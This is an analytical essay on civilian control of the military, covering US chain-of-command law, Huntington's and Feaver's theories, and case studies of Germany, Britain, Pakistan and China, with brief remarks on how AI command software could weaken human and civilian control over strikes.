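# Civilian control of AI-enabled military command and the effects of merging chains of command

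## Civilian control, human control and the chain of command

Civilian control of the military is the principle that elected and appointed civilians, not officers, decide when and how a country uses armed force. The decision to go to war is the most visible part of this control, but civilians can also direct what the military does from day to day, inspect it, and correct it when it does something they did not want. In a democracy, the executive and the legislature share this power.

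Two changes in how armed forces organise command now bear on the principle. The first is consolidation, which means merging separate commands or placing them under one headquarters or officer. The United States has the fullest public record of both the debate and the recent changes. The administration there plans to merge US Northern Command and US Southern Command into a single Western Hemisphere Command, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department of Defense* (2026). The two existing commands are combatant commands, headquarters that each direct forces from several services in one region or for one function. The second change is the arrival of AI command systems, command-and-control software in which AI sorts information, ranks targets, drafts plans or passes on tasks. Supporters of both changes want faster and better coordinated decisions.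 Critics fear that the wrong people, or nobody, will make those decisions.

### Two meanings of control

The fear that the wrong people will decide is about civilian control, meaning who holds authority over the armed forces. The fear that nobody will decide is about human control, meaning the real ability of a person, soldier or civilian, to understand, change or stop what a system does. Either kind of control can exist without the other, as an imaginary strike on an arms depot shows.

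| | Someone can still understand and stop the strike | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian leaders authorised it | The defence secretary approves the strike. The officer running it sees refugees sheltering beside the depot and calls it off. | The defence secretary approves the strike. Software then picks the aim points and releases the weapons faster than anyone can follow, with no means of recall. |
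| Civilian leaders did not authorise it | A general orders the strike without asking. He and his staff understand every step and could halt it at any moment. | A general switches on the same software without asking, and then can only watch. |

The older worry is that a general will knowingly act without civilian authority. Better oversight of the software would not prevent this, because the person overseeing it is the problem. The newer worry is that a defence secretary will approve a strike that nobody can then recall, and requiring a civilian to sign first would not help. A requirement that "a human" approve each attack therefore protects only human control, since a colonel without civilian authority can satisfy it.

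Civilian control is further complicated in the United States because Congress and the President share it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, raise armies and make the rules that govern them, but doesn't let it fund an army for more than two years at a time. The President is commander in chief. A command arrangement can strengthen the control of one and weaken that of the other.

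The term of office of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking US officer, is a small example. Arnold Punaro, a retired Marine general, was staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee when Congress passed the Goldwater-Nichols Act, the 1986 law behind most of today's command structure. Punaro (2023) recalls in *Roles of the Chairman and Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* that the drafters chose two-year terms partly so that the Senate could review a Chairman before he served four years. An officer who had not dealt properly with the legislature would risk losing the second half of his tour. In 2016 Congress switched to a single four-year term. Punaro supported the switch because he thought the threat of a hostile reconfirmation pushed officers to weigh their political popularity when they gave advice. He may well be right, but the Senate lost its chance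 to deny a Chairman his second two years, while the President can still dismiss him at will.

The same thing can happen on a larger scale. The 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, a sharply critical opinion piece, describes an administration that has concentrated decisions over the Department of Defense to a degree with few modern precedents, while Congress has mostly gone along. The pattern it describes makes sense only if one treats the administration and Congress as separate holders of civilian control, because civilians are taking power from other civilians, not losing it to officers.

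The executive assigns missions and forces to the combatant commands in a classified document, the Unified Command Plan. The Department of Defense must notify and brief Congress on significant revisions, but the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has no part in the review that leads to them. Congress can respond with legislation. A defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee has reported for fiscal year 2027 would write five geographic combatant commands into law, largely as they are now, which could disrupt the reported plans to change them.

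### Who commands in the United States

A chain of command is the sequence of people through whom lawful orders pass, from the head of government to the unit that acts. Congress has laid down the top of the American one in section 162 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, the body of federal law on the armed forces. The chain runs "from the President to the Secretary of Defense" and then "from the Secretary of Defense to the commander of the combatant command". (Since September 2025 the Secretary has also used the title Secretary of War.)

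Suppose the President decides on a strike in the Persian Gulf. He gives the order to the Secretary of Defense, who passes it to the four-star officer in charge of US Central Command, the combatant command for the Middle East. That officer passes it to his naval component, US Naval Forces Central Command, and from there it reaches a ship. Everyone below the Secretary in this chain is in the military. Every combatant commander answers to the same two civilians, with no other officer in between.

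The sentence that sets out this chain begins "Unless otherwise directed by the President", so the chain is a default that a President can change by order. Congress let the combatant commander design most of the chain below him. Under section 164 he organises his forces, sets the chain of command within his headquarters, has a say in choosing his subordinates, and produces the plans for using force in his region. By writing those plans, he in practice decides much of what the civilians above him can choose from.

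A second chain of command runs alongside the operational one, for forces not assigned to a combatant command. It goes from the President to the Secretary of Defense to the civilian secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, whose departments recruit, train and equip units and then hand them over to the combatant commands. Once a unit is assigned to a combatant command, only the Secretary of Defense can authorise its transfer, under procedures the President has approved. The services' top officers therefore do not run wars. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the Army states that the Army's Chief of Staff has no operational command over deployed Army units.

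The Chairman is outside both chains of command. Under section 152 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, he outranks every other officer but "may not exercise military command" over the other chiefs or any of the forces. He advises and plans. Section 163 allows him to support the operational chain without joining it. The President may have orders and reports between the Secretary and the combatant commanders pass through him, and the Secretary may assign him to oversee those commanders' activities, but that assignment "does not confer any command authority".

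The Joint Staff, the officers and civilians who work for the Chairman, faces tighter limits still. Section 155 of the U.S. Code forbids it to operate "as an overall Armed Forces General Staff" and denies it executive authority. A general staff is a central body of officers that plans and coordinates for the armed forces; what Congress had in mind was the Prussian version, a permanent elite corps under one chief, over which Americans argued from the 1940s onwards. The practical safeguards are rules about personnel:

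- The Chairman draws officers in roughly equal numbers from the Army, from the Navy and Marine Corps, and from the Air Force and Space Force.
- An officer may normally serve no more than four years at a stretch, and must then stay away for two.
- The staff may not exceed 2,250 people, of whom at most 1,500 may be active-duty military.

Officers serving on such terms regularly return to their services, so they have little time to form a caste. Both the tour limits and the cap on numbers lapse in wartime, and the tour limits also lapse in a declared national emergency.

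The resulting system has many military chains of command and no single officer at the top. In *Why the Idea of Unifying the Chain of Command under One Officer*, Wood (2021) draws on his time on the Marine Corps staff in the Pentagon from 2018 to 2020. He describes slow negotiation among the services, combatant commands and the Joint Staff, with no one in uniform who could simply decide. He wants people to debate an alternative in which the whole military chain would run through a single "top officer" below the civilian leaders. He also suspects that the Chairman has been growing into a similar role anyway.

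Others have noticed this drift too. In *A Wake for Objective Control*, Hoffman and Schake (2026) recall that about five years earlier, scholars with long experience of Washington had diagnosed a crisis in civil-military relations. By their account, an aggressive Joint Staff had pressed hard on mid-level civilian officials during the first Trump administration. Hoffman and Schake ask whether the officers had undue influence or the civilians had let themselves be outmanoeuvred. Either way, the Joint Staff had a great deal of influence despite being legally barred from command. Statutes determine who may give orders but have much less effect on who shapes the decision beforehand.

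### Huntington's bargain and its critics

The political scientist Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) gives the best-known explanation of why officers, who have the weapons, would accept civilian control. Huntington was trying to solve the problem that Peter Feaver later described in *The Civil-Military Problematique* (1996), which is that the military must be strong enough to do whatever civilians ask and obedient enough to do only what they have authorised.

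Huntington described two forms of civilian control. In one, which he called subjective control, civilians keep the military in check by remaking it to resemble society, according to the short definition in *Huntington in Canada* (Kasurak, 2020). Huntington objected that "civilians" are never a single body, so control always goes to a particular party, class or branch of government, and these groups compete for control of the officer corps.

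Objective control separates civilian and military roles. Civilians decide when to use force and for what ends, and officers plan and carry out operations without civilian interference. In return, officers stay out of politics altogether and serve "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state", as Huntington puts it in a line quoted in the Ashbrook Center's *Democracy at Arms*. This arrangement is attractive because civilians seem to give up nothing. A military that concentrates on its craft becomes better at fighting, and its pride in being professional makes it more obedient.

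In *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), Risa Brooks quotes a former commandant of the US Army War College who said that soldiers have grown up on the separation of spheres since they were junior lieutenants. In the same article, she makes one of the fullest cases against it.

The main objection is that nobody can say where the military sphere stops. Brooks's example is President Obama's 2009 review of the Afghan war. Senior officers, including General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, pressed for a fully resourced counterinsurgency campaign and the extra troops it required. Accounts of the review suggest that they played down the political obstacles and gave little thought to other ways of achieving Obama's actual goal of keeping foreign terrorists from attacking the United States. Ten years later, McChrystal said that the war was the civilians' responsibility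 and that he, as a "technician", had needed the troops for his operational objectives.

That is a respectable answer on Huntington's terms, because a commander had a mission and worked out what it required. But the number of troops was also the political question, because it fixed the cost of the war, its likely length and, to a large extent, its purpose. A President cannot state his aims first and receive neutral military options afterwards if he needs to see the options to know which aims are worth having. A ranked list of targets raises the same difficulty, whether an officer or a program drew it up, because this seemingly technical work contains a judgement about what is worth destroying and at what risk to bystanders.

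A defender of Huntington can reply that political and military decisions are still distinct even if the line between them is blurred. Few people, for example, want a president choosing which aircraft flies which sortie. This reply seems right for much routine military business, but it does not help with the decisions that matter most in civil-military disputes, because those tend to be both political and military.

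Brooks's second objection is that Huntington's argument is circular, because it treats abstention from politics as both a cause of professionalism and the measure of it. An officer who thinks of himself as professional can conclude that whatever he does must be apolitical. Survey evidence suggests that the norm of deference is also weaker than the theory requires. In the late 1990s, 28 percent of veterans who had served at high levels thought it appropriate for an officer to resign over an order he believed unwise. By 2013 the figure was 63 percent, and 23 percent thought the officer should resist carrying out the order even at the risk of a court-martial. These veterans were answering hypothetical questions after leaving the service, so their answers are a poor guide to what a serving general would do, but they make it harder to argue that professionalism alone ensures obedience.

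Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) describes civilians as principals and officers as their agents, much like a building owner and the contractor she has hired. The contractor knows more about the work than she does and may prefer to do it his own way. How faithfully he follows her wishes depends on how closely she watches him and what he expects to happen if she catches him cutting corners. In Feaver's theory, military obedience likewise varies with monitoring and the likelihood of punishment.

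In this model, it also matters that civilian control has two holders, because an agent can do more of what he prefers when his two principals disagree. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* applies the model to the 1990s, when the Chairman, Colin Powell, was powerful and popular, President Clinton was poorly placed to punish anyone in the military, and the executive and Congress disagreed on security policy.

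This does not mean that civilians do better the more they overrule their generals. Feaver (2011), in *The Right to Be Right*, studied President Bush's decision in late 2006 to send more troops to Iraq. Bush's key commanders recommended against the surge, so it would not have happened if he had deferred to them. Feaver thinks that if Bush had simply overridden them, the generals might have revolted and political support for the policy might have collapsed. Bush did something in between. The case for civilian control does not depend on civilians having better judgement, because in a democracy they "have the right to be wrong" (Feaver, 2024).

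### What civilians need in order to control a force

To control a military force, civilians need to know what is going on, have real alternatives to choose from, and be able to enforce their decisions. If they lack any of these, their right to decide, even wrongly, gives them little control.

Civilian leaders need information from someone other than the officer whose work they are judging; otherwise they cannot tell whether the work is good or only well presented. A Chairman who relays messages between the Secretary and the field has no command authority, but he sees every message and presumably has some influence over how and when it arrives. Congress has a harder time getting information than the Secretary does. The Congressional Research Service could find no publicly accessible way for Congress, which appropriates the money, to track what the combatant commands spend, because the money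 typically reaches them through the military departments and their component forces.

Alternatives are real only if someone has worked out each one far enough that a civilian could order it, and three sizes of the same plan do not qualify. Requiring alternatives by law has not been enough. The Goldwater-Nichols Act obliged the Chairman to offer the Secretary alternative budget proposals, but Punaro reports that Chairmen have at times just sent a short memo to say that the services' own budgets were satisfactory. Separating advice from command is meant to help, because an officer who commands the operation has his own plan to defend. John Hamre, who worked on the same Senate committee as Punaro, argues in CSIS's *Keep America's Top Military Officer Out of the Chain of Command* (2016) that no Chairman could be in the chain of command and still give a president genuinely objective advice.

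Each holder of civilian control enforces it differently. A President can dismiss a commander, and a Secretary can move forces out of his command. Congress cannot give orders to anyone in uniform. When the executive ignores a statute, Congress's remedies are appropriations, oversight and, at the extreme, impeachment, according to War on the Rocks. All of these are slow and affect the next operation more often than the current one.

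A civilian who wants to change an operation already under way depends on people further down the chain of command. If the Secretary cancels a strike, a staff officer has to receive the cancellation and understand which strike it refers to, and a crew has to be able to hold fire. In that sense, human control is part of civilian control, because a decision to stop has no effect if nobody in the chain can carry it out.

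## General staffs and single military chiefs in Germany, Britain, Pakistan and China

The General Staff of the Prussian army, and later of the German one, was the first permanent body of officers whose main job was to study war and plan the next one. Prussia built it up after Napoleon crushed its army in 1806, and other countries copied it after Prussia won three wars between 1864 and 1871. As Wood points out, most armies now have a general staff in a looser sense, a headquarters with sections for functions such as intelligence, planning and logistics. This kind is uncontroversial. People who object to general staffs are usually thinking of the Prussian kind and its effect on German politics between 1914 and 1918.

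### How the German General Staff worked

Most staff officers came through the War Academy in Berlin. After some years with a regiment, an officer sat a competitive examination, and if he passed, he studied for three years. The best graduates joined the staff on probation, and the chief kept the ones he wanted. Ability counted for more than birth or money, which was rare in a nineteenth-century army. Staff officers wore carmine stripes on their trousers to identify them.

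The Great General Staff, the part of the staff based in Berlin, studied foreign armies, ran war games and wrote the war plans. Other staff officers served with corps and divisions in the field. Officers rotated between Berlin and the field, with periods commanding ordinary troops in between. A general in the provinces therefore had a chief of staff who had trained with all the other chiefs of staff, thought much as they did, and owed his career to Berlin. This made the army unusually good at acting together without detailed orders.

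The German general staff system gave Berlin a line of influence outside the formal chain of command. In September 1914 Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch drove from army to army in France with oral instructions from headquarters. At the First Army he told the chief of staff to retreat from the Marne, and the army retreated. Its commander, who was several ranks above Hentsch, did not take part in the conversation. Historians still argue about how much authority Hentsch had.

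The chief's access to the monarch grew in stages. Until 1866 he was subordinate to the war minister. That June, just before the war with Austria, King Wilhelm I allowed Helmuth von Moltke the Elder to send orders directly to the field commanders in the king's name. In 1883 the chief also gained the right to see the monarch in peacetime without going through the minister. Because it was the war minister who answered questions in the Reichstag, the German parliament, deputies could no longer scrutinize matters that moved from his ministry to the General Staff.

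The Reichstag approved the army's budget, but from 1874 it fixed the army's size for seven years at a time, and from 1893 for five. The US Constitution, by comparison, lets Congress fund an army for at most two years at a time. By 1893 many other officers also had direct access to the Kaiser, so only he could reconcile the army's plans with the navy's or the chancellor's, and Wilhelm II, who reigned from 1888, seldom did.

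The staff's most important product was the deployment plan, which it revised every year. Its railway section worked out which unit would board which train, where and at what hour. In August 1914 about 11,000 trains carried some three million men to their starting positions. Control of the timetable let the staff determine where a war would begin, because civilians had no timetable of their own.

While Otto von Bismarck was chancellor, these powers did not make the staff supreme. During the siege of Paris in 1870 and 1871, Bismarck and the elder Moltke quarrelled over whether to bombard the city and how to end the war, and Moltke's officers tried to keep Bismarck out of their briefings. In January 1871 the king sided with Bismarck. The staff still had the same structure and gifted chief, but the king was willing to overrule him.

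### The plan of August 1914

On the afternoon of 1 August 1914 Wilhelm II signed the order for general mobilisation. Soon afterwards a telegram arrived from his ambassador in London, Prince Lichnowsky, who thought Britain might stay out of the war and keep France neutral if Germany did not attack France. Wilhelm told Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, nephew of the earlier Moltke and chief of the general staff since 1906, to send the whole army east against Russia instead.

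Moltke's account, which his widow published in 1922, is the main source for what followed. He answered that it could not be done, because nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. If the Kaiser insisted, he said, the result would be a disorderly crowd with rifles and nothing to eat. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle would have given him a different answer. They eventually agreed that the army would deploy westwards as planned and turn east later if France stayed neutral. The Kaiser also stopped a division about to enter Luxembourg, over Moltke's protests. Late that evening London cleared up the misunderstanding, and the Kaiser told Moltke to do as he liked.

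Moltke was probably right that his staff could not write a new plan overnight. Until April 1913, though, the staff had kept a plan ready for sending the main force against Russia. It then stopped updating that plan and kept only the one for attacking France through Belgium. The planners considered this a sensible way to save work, since they expected to fight France in any case. As a result, the Kaiser had full legal authority to choose a plan in August 1914, but only one was ready. Software that drafts military options could limit a leader's choices in the same way.

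General Hermann von Staabs, who had headed the railway section, was so angered by Moltke's claim that the army could not be redirected east that he published a book in 1925 disputing it. He calculated that the railways could have moved four of the seven western armies to the east by mid-August. Staabs was defending his old department's reputation, and he had years to work out what Moltke had to judge in minutes. But if Staabs was even partly right, the Kaiser gave up his choice on Moltke's word alone, without consulting the railway staff.

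The importance of this episode is easily overstated, because Britain had made no firm offer and France, as Russia's ally, was very unlikely to stay neutral. The plan did more damage by requiring the capture of the Belgian fortress of Liège within days of mobilisation, which left almost no time for diplomacy and made British entry far more likely. By most accounts the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, learned about Liège only on 31 July.

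### Resignation as a weapon, 1916 to 1918

Unlike Moltke in August 1914, his successors two years later tried to run the government. Wilhelm II made Paul von Hindenburg chief of the General Staff in August 1916, with Erich Ludendorff as his deputy and the driving force of the pair. Their victory over the Russians at Tannenberg had made Hindenburg more popular than the Kaiser, and they soon found that they could get much of what they wanted by threatening to resign.

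In January 1917 Hindenburg, Ludendorff and the navy demanded unrestricted submarine warfare. The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, believed that it would bring the United States into the war, as it did in April, but he gave way. On 12 July the two generals told the Kaiser that they could no longer work with Bethmann Hollweg and offered their resignations. Bethmann Hollweg resigned the next day. His successor, Georg Michaelis, was a little-known official whom the generals found acceptable. In 1918 they also drove out the head of the Kaiser's civil cabinet and then the foreign secretary, Richard von Kühlmann, who had told the Reichstag that force alone would not end the war.

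Formally, the Kaiser appointed and dismissed all of these people. He could have let Hindenburg go in July 1917, but he would have had to explain to the country why the hero of Tannenberg had left in the middle of a war. Feaver's model relies on civilians being able to punish officers, but here the officers could punish the Kaiser by resigning. The Kaiser accepted Ludendorff's last offer to resign in October 1918, when Germany's leaders knew that the war was lost.

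### The same staff under Hitler

The General Staff's design alone did not make it powerful. The Treaty of Versailles had banned the staff, but the army kept a disguised version. Hitler openly restored it in 1935 and dominated it. In the summer of 1938 its chief, Ludwig Beck, tried to persuade the leading generals to resign together to prevent an attack on Czechoslovakia. Ludendorff had also used the threat of resignation, for a worse cause, during the First World War. The other generals would not join Beck. He resigned alone in August, and Hitler had him keep his resignation secret.

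In February 1938 Hitler also set up a high command for all the armed forces, which answered directly to him and gave him a source of plans other than the army's General Staff. During the war it ran whole theatres without the General Staff. He took personal command of the army in December 1941 and dismissed Beck's successor, Franz Halder, in September 1942. Staff officers were at the centre of the July 1944 plot to kill him, which is evidence that the General Staff did not run the state.

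Americans have feared that a general staff would slowly take over a state's institutions, a fear Breaking Defense traces to the world wars. The German case complicates this fear because in the Second World War a political leader, Hitler, had taken over the General Staff. Its officers still planned his invasions and took part in the crimes committed during them.

### How much a stronger parliament would have changed

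One common explanation for the chancellor's fall in 1917 is that Germany lacked a parliament with real power over the government. The chancellor needed the Kaiser's confidence but not a majority in the Reichstag, so the Kaiser could dismiss him to keep Hindenburg. In Britain during the same war, when General Sir William Robertson became chief of the Imperial General Staff, the head of the army's staff, he insisted on being the government's only authoritative source of military advice. David Lloyd George, prime minister from December 1916, disliked Robertson's strategy but at first felt unable to sack him, because Robertson had the support of the King and much of the press. He built a rival source of advice in a new allied war council and forced Robertson out in February 1918. Lloyd George's government survived because the House of Commons continued to support it.

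German deputies did not always use their influence against the generals. In October 1916 the Centre Party, which held the balance in the Reichstag, declared that the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, should rely on the Supreme Command's judgement about submarine warfare. In July 1917 several party leaders, like the generals, wanted him removed, some of them because they hoped for a negotiated peace that the generals opposed. The problem persisted under the Weimar Republic's parliamentary constitution. The defence minister answered to the Reichstag, yet the deputies debated the army's secret arms work in the Soviet Union only after the *Manchester Guardian* exposed it in 1926.

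The lack of parliamentary control therefore explains a good deal, mostly because a head of government with a majority behind him has support that does not depend on the army's most popular general, and he can survive that general's resignation. He has no such support if parliament trusts the general more than him, whatever the constitution says.

### Britain's strengthened Chief of the Defence Staff

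Britain created the post of Chief of the Defence Staff in 1959. The holder ran military operations as the country's most senior officer, but until last year he could not give orders to the heads of the navy, army and air force. General Lord Richards, a former Chief, told Forces News that this had caused "inefficiencies" and "confused priorities".

The Ministry of Defence ended that arrangement on 1 April 2025. It told MPs that the Chief would now command the service chiefs and head a new Military Strategic Headquarters, which designs the force as a whole (UK Parliament, *Defence Reform*, 2025). The reform matters more for money and planning than for operations. The current Chief, Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, told the House of Commons Defence Committee in January 2026 that just under £40 billion of a defence budget of about £62 billion now goes to his headquarters and on to the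 commands under it (*The work of the Chief of Defence Staff*, 2026).

Civilians appoint Britain's Chief of the Defence Staff and can remove him. The monarch makes the appointment on the prime minister's advice, and Parliament has no vote. Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton took over in September 2025 from Admiral Sir Tony Radakin, who had completed a four-year term, according to the government's announcement, *Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton takes over* (2025). Operational orders also start with civilians. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Defence Reform* (2025), Matthew Savill, a former defence official now at the Royal United Services Institute, explained that the prime minister exercises the Crown's power over the armed forces through the Defence Secretary, and the Chief then issues the instructions.

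The Chief is one of several senior advisers to the Defence Secretary. The ministry's senior civil servant, the permanent secretary, answers for its spending and leads on policy. Savill distinguishes between policy, which is about what the country wants to achieve, and military advice, which is about what is feasible. The Chief and the permanent secretary now sit with the head of procurement and the head of the nuclear programme in a group of four called the "Quad". The Quad is not a formal board, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). Derek Twigg, an MP on the committee, complained that nobody in the group below ministers can settle a dispute. That may well slow management, but it also lets the Defence Secretary find out when his advisers disagree.

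Savill said that the policy team he used to work in had moved into the military headquarters on the grounds that its work was a military activity, which he thought made no sense. If civilians who help set the political limits on operations work for the Chief, they become less useful to ministers. The service chiefs used to be independent enough to contradict the Chief, who is now their commander. During the reorganisation of the 1980s, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher assured them in her *MT letter to Air Chief Marshal Williamson*, which the archives released in 2016, that they could still come to her directly. The ministry did not say in its April 2025 statement whether they keep that access.

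Parliament can question the Chief in person, which the Reichstag could never do with Moltke. Knighton appears before committees of both Houses, which publish the transcripts. In January MPs pressed him on a reported £28 billion shortfall. He refused to discuss the figure and said the papers for a December meeting with the prime minister were secret, but he conceded that the budget could not pay for both the existing programme and everything in the government's new defence review.

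MPs have found it harder to learn about the reform itself. In a November 2025 answer on Parallel Parliament, the government said it had no plans to publish a Command Paper, a formal policy document for Parliament, because internal governance and ministerial oversight were enough. Savill called the note the ministry had sent the committee "laughably thin". The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, is now examining the programme, according to its *Defence reform*.

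Critics in this debate expect the Chief to have too little power over the services, and hardly anyone fears that he will have too much. Andrew Curtis, a retired air force officer who has written a book on managing defence, told the committee that Defence Secretaries last two and a half years on average, while the services can wait them out. In *Reforming Defence*, a 2026 RUSI commentary, Major Laurence Thomson writes that a 2011 reform gave the services financial and planning authority without a centre strong enough to hold them to account. He expects them to test the limits of the new system as well. In Britain, then, a stronger Chief could increase civilian control by giving ministers one officer to hold responsible, where three services used to obstruct them. Ministers would still need enough independent advice to judge what he tells them.

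### Pakistan's Chief of Defence Forces

Pakistan's new system resembles Britain's on paper. Its 27th Amendment, passed in November 2025, abolished the post of Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee and created a Chief of Defence Forces. The Defence Forces Act, which the National Assembly passed in August 2026, gives this officer a joint headquarters and operational command of the army, navy and air force. It also makes him the prime minister's principal military adviser and "responsible" to the federal government, according to Outlook India's *Asim Munir's Expanding Power In Pakistan*. Indian outlets may be biased against Pakistan's army, but this account stays close to the wording of the draft.

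In Britain the Chief can come from any service, and Knighton came from the air force. In Pakistan the army chief is automatically the Chief as well, so Field Marshal Asim Munir now commands the other services while still running his own. He can also retire, discharge or retain people across the armed forces and relax the age limits for their retirement. These powers do not cover those who hold posts under Article 243 of the constitution, such as the service chiefs, but he can end the career of any other officer who disagrees with him. The government can give him further powers later, as Republic World's *Pakistan Gives Asim Munir Sweeping Military Powers* (2026) notes.

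Sakshi Post's *Pak's 27th Constitutional Amendment paves way for Gen Asim Munir* reported, when the bill reached parliament, that Pakistan's president appoints the Chief on the prime minister's advice. The term is five years and renewable, and Munir has lifelong immunity from prosecution, according to Antena 3's *Un rege înainte de toate*, a Romanian profile of him. The prime minister still chairs the National Command Authority, which decides on the use of nuclear weapons. But an army officer heads the new command that runs the nuclear forces from day to day, and according to early reports of the bill, the army chief has the leading role in choosing that officer.

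The main test of civilian control over a military chief is whether the government can dismiss him, and in Pakistan an attempt to do so led to a coup. In October 1999 Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed the army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was on a flight home from Sri Lanka. Sharif had the legal power to dismiss him, but the army seized the government the same day, and Musharraf ruled until 2008. Sharif's younger brother Shehbaz is the prime minister who oversaw the 27th Amendment.

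The legislature had little time to examine the new law. The cabinet approved the draft on 20 August 2026, according to Daily Pakistan's *Defence Forces Act 2026 Draft gets Cabinet Nod* (2026), and the National Assembly passed it the same day while the opposition walked out. Supporters say the changes improve coordination among the three services. One critic, the University of Liverpool lecturer Ayyaz Mallick, quoted by Antena 3, calls the result martial law under another name.

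It is hard to blame the single chief's post for the army's power, because the power came first. Andreopoulos observes in *For Pakistan's army, with greater power comes greater impunity* that Munir already dominated the country before he received the new authority. The old arrangement had not restrained earlier army chiefs. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto's government created the chairman's post in 1976, and a year later the army chief, Zia-ul-Haq, overthrew Bhutto. Pakistani law has mostly formalized a balance of power that already existed. The new arrangement may still make that balance harder to reverse, because a future prime minister who wanted to use the navy or air force as a counterweight to the army would find both under the army chief's command.

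### China's abolition of the General Staff Department

China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party, so any civilian control over them is party control. Their top body, the Central Military Commission, is formally two commissions, one of the party and one of the state, but they operate as one, according to Zee News' *Xi purges Chinas top generals, including Galwan commander*. Xi Jinping, who leads the party, also chairs the commission. He is a civilian, but no voter or independent legislature can remove him.

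Until 2016 four large departments stood between the commission and the troops. The most important was the General Staff Department, which directed operations and intelligence and also acted as the army's headquarters. Reformers believed that the departments had become private domains whose heads could withhold information from the party leader. In January 2016 Xi replaced all four with fifteen smaller bodies directly under the commission. One of them, the Joint Staff Department, took over much of the planning. Five new regional commands direct the forces in the field and take their orders from the commission. The reform also stressed that the commission's chairman personally has the final say.

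China centralised command by abolishing its general staff, whereas Pakistan placed a single officer over the services. Xi did not want one strong officer between himself and the forces, and he has since removed most of the officers who came close to having that role. The party expelled He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, in October 2025. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the country's highest-ranking officer, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department, according to Business Standard's *Zhang Youxia, top Chinese general purged after 'serious violations of law'* (2026).

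The legislature's standing committee did not remove Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the state commission until 28 August, seven months after the investigations became public, according to The New Indian Express' *China removes high-ranking officers Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli from key military body* (2026). On 21 September the party leadership expelled them for bribery, forming cliques and being "disloyal and dishonest to the Party", according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this official account. The bribery may be real, but the findings also include disloyalty.

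No Chinese general could do what Hindenburg did in 1917, but it is less clear that Xi is well served. The August removals left the seven-member commission with only two active members, including Xi, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The other is Zhang Shengmin, who rose through the military's disciplinary apparatus. Zhang Youxia had fought in the 1979 war with Vietnam, as few senior Chinese officers have, and Xi had kept him on past retirement age. If the charges against him are true, Xi failed for years to see what a trusted subordinate was doing. If they are a pretext, the remaining generals have learned that Xi's trust may not protect them, and they will presumably hesitate to bring him bad news. James Char, a scholar of the Chinese military in Singapore, expected more junior officers to fill the gaps and daily operations to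 go on much as before. That seems plausible, but a shortage of frank advice would affect a decision about war long before it affected routine work.

### What the four cases can show about cause

| | Who appoints and removes the top officer | Who else can advise the leader | What the legislature sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1916–18 | The Kaiser, who did not dare to lose Hindenburg | The chancellor and the navy, but nobody with another plan for the army | Ministers answer questions; the General Staff does not |
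| Britain since 2025 | The monarch, on the prime minister's advice | A senior civil servant and the heads of procurement and nuclear forces; the service chiefs now serve under the Chief | Public hearings and an audit, but few documents on the reform |
| Pakistan since 2025 | The president, on the prime minister's advice; the dismissal of an army chief in 1999 led to a coup | The heads of the navy and air force, now under the army chief's operational command | A law that passed on the day the cabinet approved it |
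| China since 2016 | The party leadership, with the legislature's formal approval | One other active member of the commission | Decisions that the party has already made |

These four cases cannot show how likely a strong military chief is to weaken civilian control. The countries differ in almost everything that might matter, including their wealth, their neighbours and how often their armies have seized power. They are also well known partly because of dramatic events, and many more countries have had a general staff that worked without incident. In Pakistan, laws that favour the army may be a result of its power rather than a cause.

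Comparing different periods in one country gives somewhat better evidence, because more stays the same. The German General Staff kept many of its methods and traditions from Bismarck's time to Hitler's, yet it lost an argument to Bismarck, brought down Bethmann Hollweg and then submitted to Hitler. Those methods and traditions alone cannot explain such different outcomes. Political leaders also differed in whether they could risk losing the chief and whether they could get a plan from anyone else.

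A strong central staff does not always come to rule the state. Hitler brought one under his control, and Lloyd George removed a chief who had a near monopoly on military advice. Pakistan's army took power twice while a separate joint chairman's post existed, so dividing the military leadership does not guarantee civilian rule. China shows that a leader can gain the power to dismiss any general without making anyone answerable to the public.

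Britain is the closest comparison for an American reform because it is the only one of the four countries where a strengthened chief works under an elected government that can clearly dismiss him. Its new command arrangement is about eighteen months old, and no prime minister has yet had to overrule a Chief of the Defence Staff with these powers during a war.

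## The American argument over a general staff and a top officer, 1942 to 2016

Between 1942 and 2016, reformers in Washington repeatedly proposed that a single officer should command the American armed forces, or at least direct them on a civilian's behalf, but Congress never agreed. Even the participants found the debate hard to follow, because they used the same few words for different things. In a student thesis on the debate's history, written at the Marine Corps staff college, Wood distinguishes between an ordinary functional staff, a Prussian-style staff and a top officer.

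The US Army adopted the functional kind of general staff from the French during the First World War, and the Joint Staff uses it today. An officer at the head of the military chain of command would not need a permanent elite of the Prussian kind. A general staff could also serve a committee, as General Thomas White of the Air Force suggested in 1958.

The title "chief of staff" also caused confusion because it could mean either a supreme commander or a senior aide who passed on the secretary's decisions. In 1983 the Department of Defense told Congress that it wanted the Chairman in the chain of command but not in supreme command. The statement did not make clear whether he could give an order on his own authority.

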